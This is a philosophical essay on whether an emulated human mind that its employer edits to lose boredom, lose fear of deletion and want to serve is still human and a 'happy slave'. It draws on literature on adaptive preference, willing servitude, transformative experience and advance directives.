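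Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if typical adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. Suppose Mara has a colleague who has been placid since birth and has never found anything boring. If days of invoices are bad for Mara, they are presumably bad for the colleague too, although nobody altered her. If they aren't bad for the colleague, a critic of edit A has to object on other grounds, such as whether the firm had the right to make it. Strictly speaking, Mara's new preferences are *installed preferences* rather than adaptive ones, because the firm designed them, whereas adaptive preferences form when a shortage of options wears someone down.

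### Patients and the public

Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects to using these arguments against disabled people who say they are happy as they are. Anyone who calls their satisfaction adaptive assumes that disability is bad for them. That is the point in dispute, and disabled people's own testimony is part of the evidence. Critics of edit A could easily make the same mistake. If they discount Mara's contentment on the grounds that boredom is a valuable human trait, they need a separate argument for its value.

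Economists have measured the gap between how people who live with a health condition rate it and how people who only imagine it do. They score a health state on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. In the *time trade-off* method, researchers ask how much life a person would give up to be healthy. Someone who would exchange ten years on dialysis for six healthy years scores dialysis at 0.6. A 2003 review by Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson cites results in which the public scored dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients scored it at 0.56. People without a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, scored it at 0.80, and people with one scored it at 0.92.

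England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence relies on the public's valuations of health states, while Swedish guidelines have preferred those of patients. Supporters of using the public's valuations argue that the public pays for the health service and that any of its members might need it one day. Others favour patients' valuations on the grounds that patients know from experience what the conditions are like.

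However, patients don't always gain when their own scores count. Health services compare treatments by multiplying the score for a state of health by the years spent in it. Ten years with a colostomy come to 8.0 on the public's score and 9.2 on the patients' score, compared with 10 for full health. Using the patients' score raises the value of keeping them alive but cuts the value of curing them from 2.0 to 0.8. If policy followed Mara's own rating, her employer would have a strong reason not to delete her but little reason to restore her boredom.

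Few conditions frighten healthy people more than *locked-in syndrome*, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. The patient is conscious but can't speak or move, except perhaps to blink or look up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire with a helper. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to use. The patients rated their present well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they fell ill. Forty-seven of the 65 (72%) chose zero or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. People who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier.

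Patients as a whole were probably less happy than these results suggest. The unhappiest may not have replied, and the 47 happy patients make up only 28% of those invited. Some may have hesitated to say they were miserable in front of a helper they depended on. The link between happiness and time could also mean that unhappy patients die sooner. One bias might have the opposite effect, because people who remember the past as better than it was would rate the present lower.

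*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) tracked members of the same association, so the samples may overlap. The researchers sent out 197 questionnaires in 2007 and received 67 back. Thirty patients rated their quality of life both then and in 2013; ten gave the same rating and eleven gave a higher one. Rousseau and colleagues point to a possible *response shift*, in which illness changes what a person means by quality of life, which parts of life matter to her, or what she counts as a high score. An edit could make any of these changes instantly. Even so, the patients' relatives don't seem to judge better. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that studies have found patients' quality of life to be better than caregivers and relatives assume.

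Only half of the happy respondents in the 2011 survey wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Bruno and colleagues concede that this complicates the reports of happiness. Some respondents may have feared surviving in a worse state. Others may have enjoyed life without much minding when it ended, which is close to the attitude that edit B produces.

When patients ask soon after the stroke to die, Bruno and colleagues advise them to wait, perhaps for a year, because they may well become happy. This advice gives more weight to the later self's judgment. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad from another, because some experiences transform what she cares about. A newly paralyzed climber might reasonably dread becoming someone satisfied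 with the view from a window, and ten years later might reasonably be glad to be that person. If so, Mara could be right to resist edit B the day before she gets it and right to welcome it the day after, and a court would still have to decide which judgment to follow.

### When the options widen

Vasanti's case persuades people because she later changed her mind. She left when she had somewhere to go, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Anyone who had discounted her earlier acceptance of the abuse could cite her own later opinion. Surveys suggest that many women have changed their answers. Baber cites figures showing that the share of women who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over a similar period. She suspects that many of the women had been reporting the local rule rather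 than approving of it, and that they answered differently once they learned how people lived elsewhere.

Some people don't change their minds when their situation improves. Baber's contrasting example is the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. They grew attached to their captors, rejected help from officials, and defended the robbers even after they were free. Baber concludes that their preferences really had changed. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer subordination after they gain access to small loans, and argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains them satisfactorily. A loan may not widen a woman's options much if her husband punishes her for earning, or she may value her standing among neighbors who admire obedient wives. So a refusal is hard to interpret even when nobody has edited the person's mind.

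Setting edit C aside, suppose a court makes the firm offer Mara varied work at the same pay and a guarantee against deletion. The unedited Mara would have taken both, but the edited Mara is indifferent. Her indifference shows little about the offers' value to her, because the edits removed the feelings that would have made them attractive. Vasanti could still change her mind throughout her marriage, because the beatings hurt and she would rather have lived without them. If someone had edited her so that she no longer minded, she might have stayed even when she was free to leave.

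Several of these accounts would give no reason to suspect a preference produced by a thorough enough edit. Khader calls a preference adaptive only if the person might give it up in better conditions, so the less able Mara is to change her mind, the less her preference fits the definition. Bruckner relies on what she would endorse after reflection, but the firm may have determined that too. Baber relies on what she would choose with full information, which she may already have. All three assumed a person who could still respond to a better offer, which is a fair assumption about most people who are poor or ill, but they were not writing about minds that engineers can alter.

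It would be too strict, as a general rule, to take a person's contentment at face value only if she could become discontented when she had reason to. A man born without a sense of smell can't miss the smell of coffee. We wouldn't rely on him to judge whether coffee smells good, but we don't conclude that he is wrong to be happy. Mara's contentment, like her testimony, is better judged one subject at a time. Her indifference to variety is almost no evidence of whether losing her boredom was a loss, but her contentment with her friendships deserves the respect we would give anyone's.

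The court could also make offers that appeal to desires the firm left alone. Edit B removed Mara's distress at deletion, but she may still want things she can have only if she continues to exist. Suppose the guarantee would let her visit her sister in the spring. If she accepts it for that reason, she was never content to be deleted and had only stopped being afraid. Like Jayamma, she would take something better once it was really available. If she says she longs to see her sister but turns the guarantee down, edit B probably damaged something besides her fear of deletion.

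Or the court could order the firm to restore boredom to a copy of Mara, then ask her about the invoices. Research on colostomies, which surgeons can sometimes reverse, suggests treating her answer with caution. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Dylan Smith and colleagues, 2006) found that former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, although both groups had lived with one. Mara might likewise remember her months of ledgers with horror, but that wouldn't show she had been unhappy at the time.

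## Is a mind edited to be willing a happy slave?

After edit C, Mara wants above all else to carry out another person's wishes. Hardly anyone wants that, though some people stop minding dull work and some grow calm about death. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a woman who comes close, the deferential wife. She dresses to her husband's taste, fills the house with his friends and has sex when he feels like it. Much of her happiness comes from thinking that she does all this well. Hill called her attitude servility and regarded it as a failure of self-respect, even if her husband never took advantage of it. She has the same rights as he has, and she either doesn't realize this or gives it no weight.

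Hill didn't suppose that anyone had designed her, but in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a government breeds a caste called Deltas for menial labor. Nurses show Delta babies flowers and then give them electric shocks, because workers who love nature are less useful to a factory. The adult Deltas are content. Most readers still find the arrangement repellent, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it.

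### A robot that loves laundry

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building artificial people who want to do the jobs that humans dislike, such as a robot with human-level intelligence that finds clean laundry as rewarding as humans find sex. He agrees that slavery is wrong, but he thinks it means work against a person's will, and nobody has to force this robot to do anything. He argues that humans didn't choose their basic desires either, and that although breeders gave retrievers their love of fetching, stopping a retriever from fetching would not be kind to it. If the robot ever reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, Petersen would consider it slavery to make the robot continue, and he would oppose that.

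The philosopher Mark Walker argued in 2006 that a robot nanny built to adore its owner's children would be a "happy slave", because its makers had taken away its chance to choose its own life. Petersen replies in *Designing People to Serve* that a robot built with an equally strong desire to sculpt would be exactly as free as the nanny. Someone who objects only to the nanny must therefore have a reason other than its lack of freedom, perhaps a belief that looking after other people's children or doing their laundry is a poor way to spend a life.

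He then imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, with one button that makes a sculptor and another that makes a launderer. Pressing the sculptor's button would not have given the launderer a better life, because it would have produced somebody else. The launderer exists only because someone pressed the laundry button, and it is glad to exist, so it's hard to say whom the button-presser has wronged. Philosophers call this the *nonidentity problem*. Petersen allows that someone who can press only one button perhaps ought to press the sculptor's, but someone who presses both has simply added a contented life to the world. If it were wrong to add lives that fall short of the best, he says, we should prevent animals from breeding.

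He admits he still senses that something here is "ethically fishy", but he gives the feeling little weight because such feelings have so often misled people about those who seemed different from themselves.

### What the willing servant lacks

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) looks for the better objection that Petersen was missing. He defines a willing servant as one who wants to serve and has no contrary desires. He adds six conditions, which rule out most of the easier complaints, such as that the servant is miserable or forced to serve. The edited Mara meets only some of these conditions.

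| Condition on the servant | Does the edited Mara meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is about as intelligent as a human | Yes |
| It has no desires unrelated to serving | No, she still has a sister she cares about |
| Serving makes it happy | Apparently |
| Its work is never immoral | Yes, if the firm's books are honest |
| It could leave at any time | Doubtful, since the firm controls the hardware |
| It has wanted to serve since it began to exist | No |

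Bales argues that even a servant who meets all six conditions has impaired autonomy, by which he means that it does not properly govern itself. He assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relationships. Nobody could explain what slavery does to a slave's autonomy without mentioning the slaveholder. He also assumes that it depends on her history, and he supports this with a story that the philosopher Alfred Mele published in 1995. Ann works at her scholarship constantly. Beth, who is in the same department, works much less but is thriving in her own way. The dean has Beth hypnotized, without asking her, until her motives match Ann's. The two women now want the same things equally strongly, yet Ann seems to be running her own life and Beth does not. The difference must lie in where their desires came from.

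Both assumptions are controversial, and Bales mostly takes them for granted. A reader who thinks autonomy depends only on how a mind works now can reject the argument here.

Given these assumptions, Bales first objects that the servant's desires are all derivative. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and to cook because a human is hungry. Even the wife in Hill's example has some wishes of her own. A being that finds all its reasons in someone else's wishes overlooks its own worth, and Bales thinks this is worse when the devotion isn't returned.

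This complaint fits a robot that wants to please people better than it fits one that loves clean laundry. His objection to the second kind is about the desire's origin: the robot has it because it is useful to the robot's maker. Every desire has causes outside the person, so he needs a way to tell which causes are objectionable. On Mele's account, as he reads it, a maker compels a new mind to have a desire if the desire is so deep that the mind has no psychological means of weakening it. Humans may be born with a few desires like that, such as the desire for food, but all of a pure servant's desires are like that, and we have many others that we can drop.

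In reply to Petersen's comparison between built-in and inherited desires, Bales prefers to say that an influence is objectionable when it shows disrespect for someone's agency. Evolution can't disrespect anybody, but a maker who shapes a mind to serve his own wishes does.

Petersen had anticipated something like this. Suppose natural selection produces people who love helping others, and the Person-o-Matic builds an exact duplicate of one of them. It seems strange to say that the original is free and the duplicate isn't. Mele's story is meant to show that two such people can differ in this way, but it is weak evidence about the duplicate, because Beth had a life before the hypnosis and the duplicate had no earlier life. Many people who are sure the dean wronged Beth would hesitate to say the duplicate was wronged.

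Bales also has to answer the nonidentity problem. If the servant would not otherwise exist, and enjoys its life, then making it has left nobody worse off. He replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom may do her no harm on balance and still be in the wrong. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Most people condemn them, even supposing that the child's life is better than no life at all. Bales accepts the explanation that parents can wrong a child by creating it without one of the central goods of a flourishing life, and he counts autonomy as one of them.

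The retrievers trouble him less, because dogs have many desires unrelated to people and often want to keep fetching long after their owners have had enough. He also doesn't think his view condemns parents who have a child in a repressive country, since they don't intend the child to be servile, and having children gives many people's lives meaning in a way that commissioning a robot does not.

He worries that he may be projecting human needs onto machines that don't share them. That worry applies much less to Mara, because her mind began as a copy of a bookkeeper's.

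### Mara was somebody first

Petersen and Bales disagree about minds that want to serve from the start. Their disagreement doesn't cover Mara, who put her sister ahead of her employer until the firm reversed that order with edit C. Petersen expressly excludes cases in which someone gives an existing person servile desires against her will, which he calls "uncontroversially wrong". Bales stipulates that his servants have no earlier desires to overwrite.

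Mara is better off than the servant Bales describes if we consider only what she desires. She has friends, memories and presumably some tastes that the firm never thought about, so on Mele's account she may keep a good deal of autonomy. But her history is worse than the laundry robot's and much closer to Beth's. The story of Ann and Beth therefore supports a complaint about edit C more strongly than it supports Bales's own conclusion.

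It also helps with edit A. Mara may be just as well off as the colleague who has been placid since birth, but the colleague is in Ann's position and Mara is in Beth's. The dean's hypnosis was objectionable even though working hard is not servile, so edit A could be objectionable even if immunity to boredom is good to have.

Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, draws a similar line while arguing that the law should generally allow people to build artificial servants. He describes a professor who wants a gifted student to continue his work and steers her into graduate school with misleading career advice. This is manipulative, but nobody would jail him for it. In another version, the professor slips a mind-control pill into her water and gets the same result. Chomanski grants that a forceful response might seem justified here, because the pill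 overrides values she had developed independently of him. He argues that people who build a new mind can't do this, because it has no earlier values to override.

The firm's edit is much more like the pill than the advice. So even someone who would let companies build servants from nothing has a reason to let a court punish Mara's employer. Chomanski also raises his own objection to building such servants, that their makers display the vice of manipulativeness. This objection is to the makers' character, so it could hold even if the servant had nothing to complain about. It clearly applies to a firm that tried one version of Mara after another until one wanted to serve.

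*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation called Emma. The company that makes her combines brain scans of thousands of volunteers, monitors her thoughts, and changes her whenever she thinks something it disapproves of. Eventually she holds the approved values deeply, and they feel like her own. The company also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her values, so she would have trouble reasoning her way out of them, which Petersen supposes a person can do.

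Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company wrongs Emma, including brainwashing and exploitation. Her cheerfulness about working for nothing doesn't answer the charge of exploitation, since the company made her cheerful about it. They doubt that creating willing servants is permissible at all, but add that the usual defense of it wouldn't cover Emma, because nobody knows how to write finished values into an emulation at the start. The company has to train her values in, and erases the thoughts and goals it dislikes as it does so. Asking for her consent doesn't help much, because her consent would also be a product of the training.

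Mara's case is clearer than Emma's because Mara began with everything a grown woman cared about, while Emma began as an incoherent average of many minds, with hardly anything one could call a belief or a desire.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to dive into the sun for science. It does so joyfully as soon as it wakes. Second Probe ends up with the same values and makes the same dive, but only after a childhood, an education and a long time spent comparing ways to live. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own. They conclude that anyone who makes a mind with a human capacity for reflection should give it a real chance to explore other values and perhaps change its own.

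Sun Probe's case is troubling because it never had this chance, but Mara did. She grew up, tried things, and worked out over decades what she cared about, and then the firm discarded her conclusions. If withholding the chance is disrespectful, overruling someone after she has used it must be at least as disrespectful.

The firm might answer that nobody lost anything. It copied Mara's file and edited the copy before running it. The biological Mara went home, the unedited emulation is safe on a disk, and the edited mind has wanted to serve since it first woke. If that mind is a new person, Petersen's defense seems to cover her after all.

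If the firm argues that the edit wronged nobody because it made her a new person, it can't also rely on her testimony to vouch for the edit. She says that she is as human as she ever was, but a new person would have no earlier time to compare with the present. She is also relieved that she is no longer bored, but if she is a new person, only someone else ever felt that boredom.

Even with that concession, the answer may not work. Petersen argues that a blank robot body couldn't complain of receiving a launderer's desires when it might have had a sculptor's, because the body isn't the person. But an emulation file already holds someone's affections and habits of reasoning before the edit, and the firm had no part in forming them. If a person begins only when her copy first runs, editing the file may be less serious than rewriting Mara while she is awake, but it is still very different from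 pressing a button on the Person-o-Matic.

### Does a slave have to be unwilling?

The edited Mara is not a slave by Petersen's definition, because she wants to do the work. The 1926 Slavery Convention, which most countries have accepted in some form, instead defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises powers of ownership. It does not mention the person's wishes. The firm copies Mara, alters her, rents out her labor and deletes her at five o'clock. If she is a person, the firm is treating her as property, however willing she is.

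It is therefore important that the servant could leave at any time, but this condition would be very hard to meet for an emulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza remark that "slavery" may be the better word for servants with no realistic way out. Suppose the firm tells Mara that she may go whenever she likes. She would still need hardware to run on, and someone would control that hardware too. She also doesn't want to go, because the firm edited her not to want to before it made the offer.

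*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) compares an emulation to a small child, who depends on others for survival, except that the emulation may stay dependent for its whole existence. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers Balthasar a deal. A frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop will grow into a human being, but that person will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar change their personality or kill them by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks that Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world can be trusted to act justly, but must refuse if people there are selfish and cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so he concludes that the ethics of making emulations depends mainly on the institutions that restrain whoever has such power over them.

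Some political philosophers are stricter. Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. But Mara's case doesn't depend on settling this dispute, since the firm has already pressed the button three times.

So "happy slave" describes her fairly, provided she is a person and really is happy. The phrase sounds contradictory only to someone who thinks slavery is wrong solely because slaves suffer or resist.

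### What this does to her standing

A patient may refuse an operation, even foolishly, because the decision is his. It is less clear that a decision is Mara's when the firm installed the desire behind it. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who agrees with his owner's politics and admires his owner's taste, whoever the owner is. If we asked Robo-Jeeves whether he was human and promised to abide by his answer, we would be letting his owner decide. Mara is a less extreme case, but she wants to please the firm more than anything else, and the firm has a large stake in whether she counts as human. Making her word final would therefore give the firm much of the control over the answer.

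This objection is to her entitlement to judge and is separate from the doubts about her reliability. Even if her answer were correct, it might not be her own in the way a patient's refusal is his own.

The objection has limits. Hill's wife may vote, sign contracts and refuse surgery, although her husband's wishes shape everything she does. No court would take those rights away from her for being too deferential. Courts cancel only particular transactions. In the English case of *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious order, promised to obey its head, and gave the head nearly all her property. The judges held that the gifts were open to challenge because of the head's influence over her, although most of them thought she had waited too long after leaving to get the property back. Nobody suggested that she had been incapable of owning property or making decisions. Likewise, a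 court could refuse to treat Mara's statement about her humanity as final when it benefits her employer, and still let her decide whom to befriend or how to spend an evening.

The firm also doesn't gain whatever entitlement she loses. A person who gets a gift by undue influence doesn't acquire the right to manage the giver's affairs. And if an employer could gain authority over its workers by editing them, it would have a strong reason to edit more of them.

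None of this shows that Mara isn't human. Enslaved people were always human, however completely their owners controlled them. Even Aristotle, who believed that some people were slaves by nature, assumed they were human. But history alone doesn't quite settle Mara's case, because most enslaved people were unwilling, and slavery changed their circumstances more than their deepest wishes, whereas edit C changed what Mara wants.

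Hill's wife and Beth are closer to her. The wife wants to serve, and Beth's desires came from the dean, but both are plainly human. Hill's criticism depends on the wife being her husband's equal, since otherwise putting him first would not be a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Garza say much the same about a talking cow, from a comic novel by Douglas Adams, that longs for restaurant customers to eat it. They argue that the cow's mental abilities make it the diners' moral equal, and they blame its designers for its inability to see this. Moral status is different from humanity, but the same reasoning applies to both, so a mind can fail to recognize that it is human and still be human.

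A judge who values self-direction could still say that edit C took away some of Mara's humanity, in the evaluative sense of the word, but would have to say the same of the deferential wife. Some people might accept that as a figure of speech, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to give the wife fewer rights. Reducing rights on this basis would be especially bad for emulations, because an employer could escape its duties to a human worker by making her servile enough.

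The comparison with human beings applies to Mara because she still resembles them. She has a sister, a past, and wishes that have nothing to do with ledgers. The comparison gives much less guidance about a mind that meets all six of Bales's conditions, since no human being has ever wanted only to serve. If the firm kept editing until only the wish to serve was left, people could reasonably doubt whether the result was human. They would doubt it mainly because of everything the firm had removed, and only in small part because of the willingness to serve.

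## Should the unedited original decide?

The firm still has a copy of the emulation from before the edits, and it could run that copy and ask whether the edited Mara is still human. The unedited Mara is bored by invoices, objects to being deleted, and puts her sister ahead of her employer. Suppose she watches the edited version work for a day and concludes that it is no longer human. Nobody adjusted her to reach this opinion. She would probably have welcomed some changes, such as one that stopped her migraines, so her rejection of these edits is better evidence than an endorsement that was certain in advance.

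She also has a claim to decide because the mind was hers to change. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would do her good, and a new strongest desire affects more of her life than most operations do. In Alfred Mele's story, the dean needed Beth's permission before having her motives changed, and any thanks she gave him afterwards wouldn't replace it.

The biological Mara has a weaker claim than the unedited copy. She could refuse the scan, and perhaps set terms for it. But once the emulation is running, the two women have separate lives, and the biological one can't consent for the other, just as a woman can't consent to her identical twin's surgery. The firm may produce a form she signed before the scan, agreeing to "reasonable adjustments". The emulation remembers signing it, but if she is a person, she can still withdraw her consent, as a patient can on the way to the operating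 room.

### What the original has never felt

The unedited copy knows boredom and dread well, but she has never lived without them. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this kind of problem famous with a story about vampires. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, you have one chance to become an elegant, immortal creature that drinks the blood of cows and chickens. Your friends have all become vampires, and they tell you that life has a purpose it never had before, that they would never go back, and that a mere human can't understand. You can't judge the new life by imagining it, because only a vampire knows what it is like. Relying on your friends seems unwise too, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

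Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it and also changes what you care about. Her real-life examples include having a first child and getting a cochlear implant after being deaf from birth.

Mara's edits may not all be transformative in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind thinks someone with a good imagination can use familiar experiences to imagine unfamiliar ones. The unedited Mara has had afternoons when she was too absorbed to notice the time, so she can form some idea of what edit A would be like. Edit C is harder to imagine because she has never wanted only to please an accounting firm,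 though she may remember feeling that way about someone she loved.

She might instead rely on people who have made the change. The same entry describes a box whose contents nobody can put into words, although everyone who looks inside is glad they did. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, who devised the example, say it would be rational to look. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) stages a debate with a vampire and says the main disagreement is over how far data about other people should guide the choice. If a hundred edited bookkeepers were happy, and nobody had selected them for saying so, the unedited Mara would have good reason to expect that she would be happy too.

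But she couldn't learn from that whether she would still be human. Paul's vampires love their new lives and don't regard themselves as human. So the original could accept everything the edited Mara says about her days and still reject her claim about what she is.

Paul recommends making such choices by asking whether you want to discover who you will become. Critics reply that this is a poor reason to have a child, because the child has interests of its own, and that it doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. The advice also makes sense only for the person who will undergo the change. The firm may know from earlier copies how an edited bookkeeper will behave, but it can't decide for Mara that she would like to find out. So the original's inexperience makes her a less reliable judge of life after the edit, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to choose that life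 for her.

### Content either way

Governments face a milder version of the problem when they steer people's choices without restricting them, for example by setting a default for people who don't choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that such *nudges* should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein considers a woman enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, who prefers it and has no wish to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have preferred that one. Sunstein admits that it may not be comforting to approve a nudge because it succeeded in changing people's preferences, and he recalls the last line of *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother.

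Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that the same thing can happen with life-changing decisions. People might be happy with their choice either way, so their own judgments don't favor one option over the other. They think measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, although there are serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

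Mara's case has the same structure. The copy the firm edited and the copy it left alone are each glad to be the way they are. The original's opinion settles the disagreement only if there is some reason to favor the earlier judgment. Terlazzo's example of a climber who dreads a life he will later be glad of casts doubt on whether there is always such a reason.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that even requiring approval both before and after the change isn't enough. He imagines two people deciding whether to adopt a child, and puts numbers on how much each values each kind of life.

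| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 12 | 8 |
| First person, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Second person, before | 120 | 128 |
| Second person, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The second person favors adopting beforehand and is still glad of it afterwards. But he used to value either life at 120 or more, and adopting has made him value the life he has at only 12. An edit could do this too. If it flattened all of Mara's feelings but left her slightly preferring her new state, the original and the edited mind might both approve of the edit even though it was a disaster.

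Pettigrew's solution is that a person chooses on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, and should take a weighted average of their valuations. Suppose the present self counts for three-quarters and the future self for one-quarter. For the second person, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the government shouldn't nudge him toward it. For the first person, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. A nudge toward adoption is then legitimate, although Pettigrew introduces this case as one where a nudge seems wrong. Adopting comes out ahead for the first person whenever the future self counts for more than one-thirtieth.

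The firm can set how much the edited self values her new life. Suppose the unedited Mara values her ordinary life at 12 and the edited life at 0. If the edited self counts a quarter as much as the original, the firm has to make her value her new life at more than 48. If she counts a twentieth as much, it has to be more than 240. Unless there is a limit to how much a mind can value its life, the firm can always set the value high enough to outweigh the original's preference. Pettigrew does let a person ignore a future self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, but devotion to an accounting firm isn't abhorrent. His method may suit changes whose effects nobody designed, but it can't protect someone from an editor who chooses what the edited self will value.

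Paul has objected that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. That is less of a problem here, because the edited and unedited Maras exist at the same time and can argue with each other. Pettigrew also thinks a present self can owe something to a past self who made sacrifices for her. The original Mara spent years learning the bookkeeping that makes the edited Mara worth running, so her wishes may still deserve some weight after the edit.

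### A happy patient and her earlier instructions

Doctors already have to choose between an earlier self and a later one. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described visiting a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She painted much the same picture again and again, loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

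The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia, and that she now has pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably let her go on painting, but Dworkin would withhold them. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo still has pleasures, but he thinks she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so respecting her autonomy means following the opinions she formed earlier.

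Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that a healthy person who signs such a document knows little about life with dementia and may be wrong to dread it. She also argued that many people never form a plan for their life as a whole. The woman with dementia who now needs antibiotics may have so little in common with the woman who signed that it is unclear why the signature should bind her. Dresser thinks doctors and courts should protect the patient in front of them.

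In a 1999 paper, Agnieszka Jaworska disputed Dworkin's account of what patients have lost, arguing that many people with moderate Alzheimer's can still value things. Valuing an activity is more than wanting it, because someone who values it thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. She cites Dr. B, a patient who took great pride in helping a researcher with his study and dismissed the games at his day center as "filler". He couldn't plan a life, but he still had convictions about what was worth doing. Jaworska thinks his carers should help him act on those convictions rather than look only to his past.

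None of the three gives the unedited Mara authority merely because she came first. Dworkin lets the earlier self decide because the later one has lost a capacity, and he would let a competent patient revoke her own instructions. The edited Mara can follow an argument, look back over her life and manage a set of accounts, so by Dworkin's reasoning her opinion now seems to be the one that counts.

The original Mara could argue that edit C took away the edited Mara's capacity to decide one thing, whether to keep her desire to serve. English law treats capacity as specific to each decision, and a person lacks it if an impairment of the mind leaves them unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information. In 2012 an English judge found that a woman with severe anorexia understood the facts about eating but couldn't weigh them, because her compulsion to keep calories out of her body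 overrode everything else. A court might conclude that the edited Mara's desire to serve has the same effect when she considers whether to keep it. It would be harder to argue this about edit A, since someone who is never bored can still weigh reasons for wanting to feel bored.

### What the Dutch court decided

In 2016 a doctor at a Dutch nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's. The woman had signed a request for euthanasia while still competent, but its wording left some doubt about whether she meant to choose the moment herself. In the nursing home she often said she wanted to die, but at other times said it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. When the woman moved during the procedure, her relatives held her.

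A court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court agreed in April 2020. The country's euthanasia law lets a written request take the place of a spoken one when a patient can no longer express her will. The Supreme Court held that this applies to patients with advanced dementia if the request covers that situation. A doctor need not ask such a patient to confirm her request, and may interpret unclear wording using other evidence of her intentions.

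The earlier self's request isn't enough, because the law also requires the doctor to be convinced that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A Dutch doctor couldn't end Margo's life on the basis of her signed request while she was happily painting. The Supreme Court added that a patient's words or behavior can rule euthanasia out if they show that she isn't in the condition she had described.

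Suppose Mara had left instructions to delete any copy of her that somebody edited to love its work. By analogy with the Dutch rule, the firm couldn't carry them out if the edited copy were content. Richter (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about brain implants in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*. He thinks that if an implant changes only a patient's personality, removing it against her present will would be too intrusive, even if she had asked beforehand for its removal in that case.

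These cases are about what others may do to the later self. A woman may be fully entitled to refuse an edit without being entitled to have the later self destroyed.

### A choice made with the current off

A 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease came closer to Mara's situation, because his doctors could move him between two states by adjusting the stimulation from electrodes implanted in his brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) reports that the stimulation eased his symptoms but made him manic three years after the operation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgment returned, but he was too disabled to leave his bed, and they could find no setting in between.

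He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that hardly worked, or in a psychiatric ward, able to move but manic. The doctors judged that he was competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it on. As he wished, they had him legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward.

The doctors asked the man with the current off because he was competent then, not because that state came first. Even with the current off, he wasn't simply his original self, since he had had Parkinson's for years. If the disease had caused the mania and the stimulation had restored his judgment, the same reasoning would have led them to ask him with the current on. The case therefore supports the unedited Mara over the edited one only if the edits damaged her judgment. But it does support letting her agree to an edit, because the man knowingly chose to become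 someone whose decisions his doctors would not accept, and they respected that choice.

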